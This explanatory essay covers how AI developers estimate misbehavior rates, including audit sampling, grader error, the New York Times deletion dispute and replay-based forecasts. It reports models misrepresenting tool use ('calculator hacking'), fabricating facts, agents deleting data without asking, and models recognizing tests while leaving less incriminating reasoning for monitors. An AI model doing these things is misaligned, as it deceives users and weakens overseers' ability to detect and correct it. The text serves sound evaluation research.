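A random audit sample is a set of conversations chosen at random and checked for misbehavior, whether or not anyone flagged them. Suppose the provider handles 10 million conversations and draws one sample from the flagged ones and another from the rest.

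| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Drawn at random and reviewed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Misbehavior found | 200 | 5 |
| Rate | 20% | 0.1% |
| Estimated cases in all traffic | 10,000 | 9,950 |

The total is 19,950 cases, a prevalence of about 0.2%. Unflagged conversations have a rate 200 times lower than flagged ones, but there are 199 times as many of them, so they contain about half of the cases.

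The estimate for unflagged cases rests on only five observed cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3,200 to 23,000. The interval for flagged cases is 8,800 to 11,200. Prevalence is therefore about 0.13% to 0.33%, and the share of cases outside the flags could be as low as a quarter or more than two thirds. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged cases, so a team with time to review more conversations would reduce it most by reviewing unflagged ones.

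Flags still help the provider choose which conversations to review. If it had sampled at random from all traffic, it would have needed almost 10,000 reviews instead of 6,000 to estimate prevalence equally well. The saving grows if the classifier catches a larger share of the misbehavior.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The same correction works when a provider samples conversations at many different rates. Each reviewed conversation counts for one divided by its chance of selection. In the example, a flagged conversation had a 1 in 50 chance and counts for 50, while an unflagged one had a 1 in 1,990 chance and counts for 1,990.

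Someone who has the 6,000 reviews but not the weights might divide 205 cases by 6,000 and get 3.4%, which is about 17 times too high. The provider therefore has to record each conversation's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because nobody can work it out from the text afterwards.

A provider that scores all its traffic can refine this by sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably most common. But each case found in the low-scoring bulk of the traffic then counts very heavily in the estimate. Even in the simple example, one more case among the unflagged conversations would have raised the estimate by a tenth.

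Weighting can't correct for conversations that had no chance of being selected because the provider had already deleted the text or never stored it. Using other conversations to represent them requires assuming that the two groups are alike.

### When the threshold moves

Suppose the provider loosens the classifier's threshold so that it flags 1% of conversations instead of 0.5%, while the model and its users stay the same.

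| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Misbehavior among flagged | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Rate among flagged | 20% | 11% |
| Misbehavior among unflagged | 9,950 | 8,950 |
| Prevalence | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The change in threshold raised the number of flagged cases by 10% and cut the rate among flagged conversations nearly in half. A manager could mistake the first change for worse behavior by the model or the second for an improvement. The additional 50,000 flags contained only 1,000 cases, or 2%, because the classifier had already caught the more obvious ones.

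Changing the threshold can also hide a real change in the model. If the provider moved the threshold from 1% back to 0.5% while the model began to misbehave 10% more often across all conversations, the number of flagged cases would stay at 11,000, and a dashboard built on flags would show no change. An estimate that includes the unflagged conversations would rise from 0.2% to 0.22%, although the provider would need a much larger sample than 5,000 to detect so small a change.

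### A classifier that learns from its own flags

Confirmed flags are an obvious source of training data when providers retrain their classifiers. Suppose a million conversations a month include 1,000 requests for fake bank messages and 1,000 for fake apartment listings. The classifier flags 800 of the bank message requests but only 200 of the listing requests, and reviewers confirm all 1,000 flags. The team then retrains the classifier, using the confirmed cases as harmful examples and unflagged conversations as harmless ones.

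The new training data contain 200 listings marked as fraud and 800 marked as harmless, so the classifier learns that fake listings are mostly harmless. The next month it might catch 900 bank messages and 50 listings. The reviewers see fewer mistakes because the classifier has become very good at bank messages. They also see three quarters less listing fraud, and may well conclude that it is disappearing. When the team retrains on these results, the classifier misses even more listings. Leaving the unflagged conversations out of the training data slows this down but doesn't stop it, since the classifier still gets no examples of the kind of listing it missed.

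Researchers who study algorithmic decisions call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own choices determine which cases get a label. Their usual example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if a judge releases him, so a program trained on court records has no direct evidence about the defendants whom judges kept in jail. Predictive policing has a similar feedback loop, because police who patrol where they made arrests last year will make more arrests there this year.

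Selection bias is easier to correct for classifier flags than for bail decisions, because a provider can read an unflagged conversation as long as it still has the text, whereas nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done. Unflagged conversations lack labels because reading them costs money and intrudes on people's privacy, and a small random sample limits both the expense and the intrusion. In the first month of the example, 5,000 unflagged conversations drawn at random would contain about five missed frauds, four of them listings. That is too few to train on, but enough for the team to see what kind of example it needs to collect.

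### Filters that come before the flag

In the worked example, the provider could sample from all 10 million conversations, but in practice contracts and users' choices remove many of them before sampling.

Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly at random from OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic, so flags did not influence the selection. But they excluded users who had opted out of training, Temporary Chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. They describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

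A rough calculation shows how much such filters can remove. If 4 million of the 10 million conversations come from business customers, and 30% of the other 6 million come from people who refused training, 4.2 million remain. If a tenth of these are temporary or deleted, the provider can sample 3.78 million, or 38% of the total. The formula for flagged and unflagged traffic applies here too. If the model misbehaves in 0.2% of the conversations the provider can sample, the prevalence in all traffic could be anywhere from 0.08% to 62%, unless the provider assumes that the missing conversations resemble the ones it has.

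That assumption is weakest for business traffic. Companies use models for long tasks with access to files and databases, so a rate from consumer chats is weak evidence about business use. People who opt out of training may differ less from everyone else, although they probably include a larger share of lawyers, doctors and programmers with confidential work.

Bans change the traffic a model receives. Suppose people ask for help with fraud 2,000 times in March and the model helps in 200 cases. The provider bans the most active fraudsters, and in April there are 500 requests, of which the model helps with 100. Prevalence has halved, which is good for the public, but the model now helps with one fraudulent request in five, up from one in ten. To know whether its model is getting better at refusing, a developer has to divide the number of requests the model helped with by the number of forbidden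 requests, and the requests the classifier misses affect that second number too.

### Deleted conversations and the *New York Times* case

Unlike the other filters, deletion lets a user remove a single conversation because of what the model did in it. A court considered this problem in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, but with tens of billions of stored chats, the two sides could only estimate this from a sample.

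In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything. At the same hearing, though, she described a hypothetical user who gets past the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all his searches. In May, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

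Three days after the order, Wang refused OpenAI's request to reconsider it. She pointed out that the company was assuming, without saying so, that the deleted chats were no different from the kept ones, so deletion would not affect a sample. She left open whether infringers delete more often and invited both sides to propose a way to test it. In June, the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

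In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence of anyone deleting chats to hide what they had done, and that the tens of billions of chats it kept were more than enough for a representative sample. The first point was fair, but the number of kept chats doesn't make a sample representative, because keeping more of them provides no more information about the deleted ones.

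OpenAI had a stronger argument about the API, where customers cannot choose which logs to delete because all of them normally expire after 30 days. Expiry on a fixed schedule removes good and bad conversations alike, so it shrinks the pool without the distortion that occurs when users choose what to delete.

### Testing whether deletion matters

OpenAI's *[Proposed] Order re* (2025) suggested a direct test. OpenAI would draw two random samples of five million entries each from one month of its American users' logs, one from all chats and the other excluding temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. It would then search the prompts in both samples for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", and count the results.

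The design was sensible but not very sensitive, because kept chats make up most of both samples. OpenAI interpreted the publishers' own figures as a concession that at most 0.006% of the chats could bear on their claims, or 300 in five million. If deleted and temporary chats were a tenth of the total and contained such material three times as often as kept chats, the sample of all chats would have 360 cases and the sample of kept chats 300. Chance alone often produces a gap of about 25, so a gap of 60 would be barely detectable. If OpenAI had compared five million deleted or temporary chats with five million kept ones, the samples would have had 900 and 300 cases.

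OpenAI's version does show how wrong an estimate from kept chats would be. In this example, the estimate would be a sixth too low, which might not matter much. The choice of keywords is a bigger weakness. A search of the prompts would miss a user who pastes in the first paragraph of an article and asks for the rest, and would count every student who asks when the *New York Times* was founded.

OpenAI ran a comparison that is the best test so far of whether people delete the conversations in which a chatbot did something wrong. The publishers' motion for sanctions against the company (News Plaintiffs, 2026) mentions the comparison, but the result is redacted in the public copy.

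The publishers also allege that deletion damaged the sample of 20 million chats that OpenAI eventually gave them. They say OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected chats, about 5%, because it had since deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but whoever is right, replacing deleted chats with surviving ones biases an estimate if the two groups differ. For example, if a problem appears in 0.2% of the surviving chats and 2% of the missing 5%, a sample filled in with surviving chats gives a rate of 0.2% when the true rate is 0.29%.

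News Plaintiffs describe how redaction can also spoil a random sample. OpenAI first delivered the 20 million chats with more than 19 billion redactions, which an AI tool had made to protect users' privacy. At a hearing in January 2026, Wang called the data "unusable", and a week later OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. Anyone planning an audit has to decide how much reviewers must see. For example, a reviewer needs the name of a case to judge whether a model invented a court ruling, but a cautious tool would probably remove that name.

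The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

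A developer can avoid most of this bias without a court order. OpenAI told the court in 2026 that it keeps even chats marked for deletion for 30 days, "so that we can go back". If the developer draws and grades its random sample within those 30 days, users' deletions won't distort the result. It is less clear whether the developer should grade a chat that a user has just deleted. A program that reads the chat, adds one to a count and keeps no text would intrude less than a person reading it.

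### Graders that make mistakes

People can read 5,000 conversations, but a developer needs a model to grade much larger samples, and the model will make mistakes. Suppose the model catches 80% of the misbehavior and wrongly marks 0.1% of the good conversations. Among the 5,000 unflagged conversations, it would mark four of the five real cases and about five harmless conversations, so the observed rate would be 0.18% when the true rate is 0.1%.

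A standard formula corrects for this:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With these figures, the correction gives (0.18% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), which is 0.1%. But the developer has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it knows only that the rate is between 0.05% and 0.15%, the corrected figure could be anything from 0.04% to 0.16%.

Someone can find the false alarms in less than an hour by reading the nine conversations that the grader marked. The missed case is much harder to find because it is among the 4,991 conversations that the grader passed. This is a smaller version of the problem with unflagged conversations. The developer could measure the grader's recall on known bad conversations, but the result would probably be too high because those are mostly cases that somebody has already caught.

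Definitions matter as much as error rates. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 as their grader and caution that their rates come from a fixed procedure that may be imperfect. Their category for fabricated facts covers only information that the model presents as true although its written reasoning indicates otherwise, so honest mistakes don't count, however harmful. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would get a lower rate without becoming more truthful. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on written reasoning and warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

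### How many conversations a rare failure needs

If a reviewer reads *n* random conversations and finds no misbehavior, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For example, if a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, a reviewer who reads 3,000 at random has about a 5% chance of finding no cases.

The table applies this rule to a provider with 10 million conversations. The reading time is for one person who spends five minutes on each conversation and works 40 hours a week.

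| Random conversations, all clean | Upper limit on the rate | Cases that could remain in 10 million | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 3 days |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6,000 | 10 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 | 40 years |

Williams and colleagues faced a stricter version of this problem because they wanted to find kinds of misbehavior nobody had thought of yet. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the overall risk of missing one below 5%, a new kind had to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average, which gave a threshold of about 0.003%, or one conversation in 35,000. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic, which is good evidence that none exists above that threshold, provided the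 audit was as sensitive as they assumed.

Below the threshold, their sample gives little protection. In their example, a catastrophic failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations. Someone who reads a million would have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would have to read 30 million to have a 95% chance. They suggest skewing the sample toward conversations where misbehavior is more likely, then correcting for the skew by weighting by the chance of selection. Flags are one way to skew the sample, and probably a good one for failures that resemble misuse.

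When reviewers find no cases, the upper limit on the rate is 3/*n*, but the best single estimate needn't be zero. Williams and colleagues add half a case to the count and one conversation to the total before they compute a rate, so no cases in 5,000 conversations becomes 0.01%. They do this because they compare rates by dividing one by another, which is impossible if the divisor is zero.

Measuring a change in a rate takes more conversations than measuring the rate itself. To test whether an update cut a misbehavior from 0.1% to 0.05%, a developer needs about 47,000 random conversations from before the update and as many from after, and would still miss the improvement one time in five. Traffic also changes over time, and for a typical category in the study by Williams and colleagues, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation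 may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt. A developer that compares one week in March with one week in April can therefore easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of its update.

### Estimates from real traffic

Social networks faced this problem before AI companies did. Counts of removed posts rise when a platform's detectors improve, even if users post nothing worse than before. Meta therefore also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating material. It has reviewers label the content in a random sample of views, then publishes the estimate. YouTube publishes a similar figure. The method would work well for chatbots too, but it intrudes more on privacy there because a chat, unlike a viewed post, has usually had no human reader except the user.

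AI companies publish less about how they sample. For one arrangement with business customers, OpenAI documents that it may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review. If OpenAI draws that sample at random and records each request's chance of selection, it can estimate how much unflagged content contributes to prevalence for those customers. The documentation doesn't give the sample's size or selection method, so the sample might equally consist of requests that looked slightly suspicious.

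The most prominent public estimates are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
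| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The shares of users are three to seven times as high as the shares of messages, so a comparison with another company's figures is meaningless unless both companies count users or both count messages. The two figures in the row on suicide also use different definitions, as the one for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

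OpenAI says these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly, and that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users change. It also acknowledges that its detectors raise false alarms. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that also wrongly marks one ordinary message in 10,000 would double the estimate. OpenAI published neither its detectors' false-alarm rates nor the size of its sample, so outsiders can't correct the estimates.

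The figures describe users and do not directly measure how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but it did not report the rate before the update. It also published scores on tests made of deliberately difficult conversations, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the error rates on these tests as "not representative of average production traffic".

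These estimates can't reliably be combined with the rates of bad replies that Williams and colleagues measured in March 2026, because the two studies covered different users, models and months, and probably defined emotional reliance differently. Williams and colleagues found 32 bad replies per 100,000 for emotional reliance, while the October estimate was 30 messages per 100,000 that showed signs of attachment. Dividing the first rate by the second would mean that the model answered badly more often than the subject came up.

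Even experts differ on what counts as a bad reply. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate its model's responses in serious mental-health situations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If the clinicians all erred equally often and independently, each would be wrong in about 15% of cases. They would presumably agree far more often about ordinary chats, but the difficult conversations determine the estimate, so the choice of clinician could move it more than a change of model does.

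## Tests built from past failures and tests built from ordinary traffic

A random audit sample measures a model that people already use. A new model has no traffic to sample before its release, but the developer still has people's conversations with the previous model and can have the new one answer the same messages.

### Replaying a stored conversation

Suppose the woman who wanted a letter to her landlord sent three messages and got a reply to each. To turn her chat into a test, the developer picks one of her messages, perhaps the second, and leaves out everything after it. The new model writes its own reply to that message, and a grader, usually another model with written instructions, checks the reply for a particular misbehavior, such as citing a tenancy law that doesn't exist.

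The developer learns about only one of the new model's replies. The woman might have answered that reply differently, so her third message may no longer fit, and the chat still contains the old model's first reply. Williams and colleagues, who used replays to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave, found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. But replays would make it hard to find a fault that develops over months, like the one the Raine family alleges, because every replayed message comes after months of the old model's replies.

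The developer first has to choose which chats to replay. It can collect the ones in which an earlier model failed, or draw chats at random.

OpenAI has long collected failures for its system cards, the documents in which it describes the safety tests of a new model. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI said it had designed one set of realistic conversations, the Production Benchmarks, to be harder than an older set, and that it expected lower scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) still includes such a set, now also called Challenging Prompts. OpenAI built it around cases its existing models weren't yet handling well.

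### Why an unchanged model seems to improve

Models answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a good reply on one try and a bad one on the next. If a developer builds a test from prompts that the old model answered badly once, the prompts it often answers badly are the most likely to be included, but some that it rarely answers badly are included by chance.

Suppose 1% of prompts are hard for the model, with *p* = 0.5, and the other 99% are easy, with *p* = 0.001. The model answers 100,000 prompts, the developer keeps every prompt that got a bad reply, and the same model answers those prompts again.

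| | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Bad replies on the first try (these prompts form the test) | 500 | 99 | 599 |
| Bad replies to the same prompts on the second try | 250 | 0.1 | about 250 |

The model's failure rate on the test falls from 100% to about 42%, although the model has not changed. Its failure rate on all prompts is 0.6% both times. This is regression to the mean, in which a result that was extreme partly by luck is usually followed by a less extreme one.

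In general, the expected failure rate on the second try is

E[p²] / E[p]

where E means the average over all prompts. A prompt has to fail once to get into the test and again to fail it, which is why *p* appears squared on top. Here the formula gives 0.0025 / 0.006, or 42%. If every prompt had the same *p*, the second try would show the ordinary failure rate, and the fall from 100% would be enormous. If each prompt always failed or never did, there would be no fall at all. Developers usually don't know where their own model lies between these extremes, so they can't subtract the effect by guesswork.

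They can measure it by running the old model on the test again. Suppose the old model fails 42% of the test on its second try, and a new model is half as likely to fail on every prompt. The new model then fails about 21%. Comparing this with the original 100% makes it look as if 79% of the failures are gone, but comparing it with 42% gives the correct figure of 50%. OpenAI's card for Astra lists earlier models' scores on the same tests, which is the right comparison.

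A second distortion remains after the rerun. Suppose the new model rarely fails on the old hard prompts but often fails on a different 1%. Its failure rate on all prompts is still 0.6%. On the test, it fails only about 0.2% of the time, against 42% for the old model, because the test contains almost none of the prompts it often fails on, which were unknown when the test was built.

OpenAI's jailbreak results probably include some of this effect. Its card has a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacking models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Astra refused more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Astra may well be more robust, and OpenAI also tested it with attackers that adjust their strategy during a conversation, but the size of its lead on the fixed set doesn't measure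 how much more robust it is.

### A random draw against a set of failures

Williams and colleagues compared the two kinds of test by checking forecasts from each against live traffic. They analyzed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They excluded business traffic, Codex and users who had opted out of training, so the forecasts don't cover them.

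For each launch after GPT-5, the team had the new model answer a random sample of the previous model's chats, graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and used the resulting rates as its forecast. The alternative forecast came from Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that had made earlier models fail. The set covers only nine categories, all of disallowed content. For GPT-5.4, the team also converted each Challenging Prompts score into a rate by fitting a line to the same category's scores and real rates for the three earlier models.

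The raw scores show why a conversion is necessary. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast from replayed chats, per 100,000 replies | Rate in live traffic, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
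| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Graphic violence was the model's worst category on the Challenging Prompts test, but in live traffic, bad replies involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. The failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% under GPT-5.2 to zero on the test, but only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 in live traffic. Converting the test's zero into a live-traffic rate gave 0.7 per 100,000, which was 16 times too low.

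The most quoted result is about predicting whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The replays were right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of those five concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts gave no direction because all four models scored 0.0%, while the rate of extremist content in traffic rose from about 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

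Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate hardly changed, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and Challenging Prompts did so in 16. Although getting the direction of a tiny change wrong does little harm, these totals are a fairer guide to what a developer would experience, because a developer can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5.

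Overall, the replays did no better than a forecast that every rate would stay where it was under the previous model. Williams and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that the replays would do better. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. Nine of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the no-change forecast was hard to beat in those categories.

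The overall result obscures one large success and one large failure. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools 207 times per 100,000 replies, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. The replays predicted 198, whereas assuming no change would have given 65. For fabricated facts, the replays predicted a drop from 268 to 127, but the actual rate was 322. The replays were closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that moved and in 3 of the 9 that did not. Their record in the categories that moved matters more, because the point of testing is to find unwelcome changes.

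According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because common misbehaviors tend to stay common from one model to the next, so last month's rates would correlate well too.

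Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and replaced them on 20 April with forecasts from an improved version of the method. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at its misbehavior rates. After looking, they found two mistakes in their baselines, both of which had made the replays look better than they were. One was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 268. After correction, the replays' advantage over Challenging Prompts in forecasting rates was barely statistically significant, and the team no longer counts this result as confirming their hypothesis. Few company papers include this kind of detail, and it makes the rest easier to believe.

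### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched, is the best argument for using replays but also for not relying on them.

The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a set of past failures could not have included it. Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 chats, and their automated search for new kinds of misbehavior found the behavior. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before the release. The researchers call this limited evidence because it is one case and the behavior was fairly common.

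The replays put GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate in live traffic was 35.2, or 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so OpenAI would have expected the rate to fall to a sixth of that, but instead it tripled.

To find out what went wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' chats. This would have fixed the forecast if the problem was that people had begun to ask for different things than in the old chats, but it helped little. The large errors came mostly from differences between the replay setting and the live product. Without those differences, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and has since changed it. It makes sense that a misbehavior involving a tool would be the most sensitive to such details, since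 the model can misuse the tool only if the tool works in the replay as it does for users.

### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to replay because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. To continue a coding session from March, a new model needs the files as they were in March. It also must not have access to the real systems, or it could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

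OpenAI uses a second model to simulate an agent's tools. When the agent asks to run a command, the second model invents a plausible result. At first, a judging model shown a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Williams and colleagues then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from the date of that session, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%.

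Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used this method to compare it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models continued 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. The tasks weren't chosen based on either model's failures, so the comparison avoids both distortions described above. A monitor flagged runs as seriously misaligned if a reasonable user would strongly object to them, for example because the model deleted stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be due to chance.

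It's less certain that Astra behaves twice as well. The monitor relies largely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the 39 missing cases may have occurred without the monitor recognizing them. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' coding tasks differ from those of its customers.

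Astra's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. This weakens one of the method's main advantages, that replayed tasks are hard to tell from real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In the ChatGPT study, a detector classified 5.1% of replayed chats and 5.4% of live chats as tests, but it recognized almost every conventional test, usually by its format. Real chats in which a model failed have the same advantage as randomly drawn ones. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases.

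### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic to replay, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat, the public collection of volunteers' chats, could take its place. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random, had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the results with the rates in live traffic.

The public chats worked better than one would expect, given that people wrote them in 2023 and 2024. In a similar test on three of the models, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the public chats at about the same rate as with ChatGPT's users.

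Sheahan and Carroll singled out six categories of behavior connected with agents, including false claims to have finished a task. WildChat's errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Little in the collection resembles an agent's work. About two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. The comparison probably understates the problem, since the real rates came from ChatGPT rather than from Codex, where agents do much longer tasks.

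Outside testers also don't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to decide whether a false statement was deliberate. Without that reasoning, the average error on the misalignment categories grew only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The larger increase is unsurprising because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning contained doubts.

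OpenAI had used WildChat before in nearly the opposite way. According to thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, OpenAI tested o1 on the 200 conversations in each category whose last user message got the highest score from its moderation program. Because the conversations were chosen by moderation score, the test could reveal little about faults such as lies about finished work.

Public data allows comparisons between companies, which private logs don't. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to mark any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll note that a judge from OpenAI may favor OpenAI's models. They are also unsure whether the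 agreement means that ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behavior or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

Random samples of chats go out of date, and Williams and colleagues concluded that they might have done better with only the most recent ones. So a developer needs fresh ordinary conversations for every release. Retention exceptions can make that difficult because flagged conversations may stay in storage long after ordinary ones are deleted, and a team that builds its tests from whatever is left could end up with mostly flagged ones.

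### Conversations that users reported

User ratings are another source of failure-based tests, because both Anthropic and OpenAI treat rating an answer as permission to use the chat. In December 2025, Anthropic described a test it had built from conversations users had shared through Claude's feedback button, in which they discussed suicide, self-harm or other mental-health struggles.

Unlike in an ordinary replay, Anthropic leaves the older model's replies in the chat, including the poor ones, and asks the new model to continue as if it had written them. Models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said, so the test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73%, and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic notes that these figures don't measure how likely Claude is to respond well from the beginning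 of a conversation.

On two other tests, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single invented messages from people at clear risk and in 56% of longer invented conversations. All three tests concern the same model and subject, but none measures the share of real conversations with suicidal users that went wrong.

The comparison between models also has a weakness. Anthropic reports that older Claude models wrote the conversations but doesn't name them. If Opus 4.1 was among them, the test includes some of its own failures, and its 36% partly reflects how the conversations were chosen. User feedback may also miss some failures, because someone in a crisis may not think to press the feedback button, and a person whom the chatbot has led into a delusion may be pleased with it.

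For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Anthropic used a broad set of older chats without picking out the bad replies. The scores were much lower. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5%, and Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, 37%. Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and pushback, since it had trained Haiku to disagree more. Some of the chats presumably needed no correction, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it scored those. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that all three models did far better than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy in invented scenarios.

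OpenAI's card for Astra describes a 2026 test with similar origins. It uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users had reported as containing factual errors, and measures both whether the new reply contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. The second measure is more prone to regression to the mean, because even an unchanged model would repeat only some of its old errors. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and warned that the error rates are much higher than in normal use. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the conversations came from Sol.

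Users also can't report errors they don't notice. The woman with the landlord might send the letter without learning that the law in it is invented, and then her chat wouldn't be in the test.

### What a random draw misses

OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts in its launch decisions even though the replays forecast better. It estimates that its replays can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Some of the worst things a model could do are rarer than that, such as giving workable advice to someone building a biological weapon. If only a few people a year make a serious attempt, a random sample of traffic will almost certainly include none of their messages.

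A team that has collected 300 such attempts can have a new model answer all of them in an afternoon. For this kind of harm, the developer mainly wants to know whether the model can fail at all, and on what. Failures that people collected on purpose are much better for that than ordinary traffic, though they won't show how often the model will fail in use.

Some evidence suggests that fixing such failures helps outside the test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and found that improvement on them led to safer behavior in actual use. OpenAI gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

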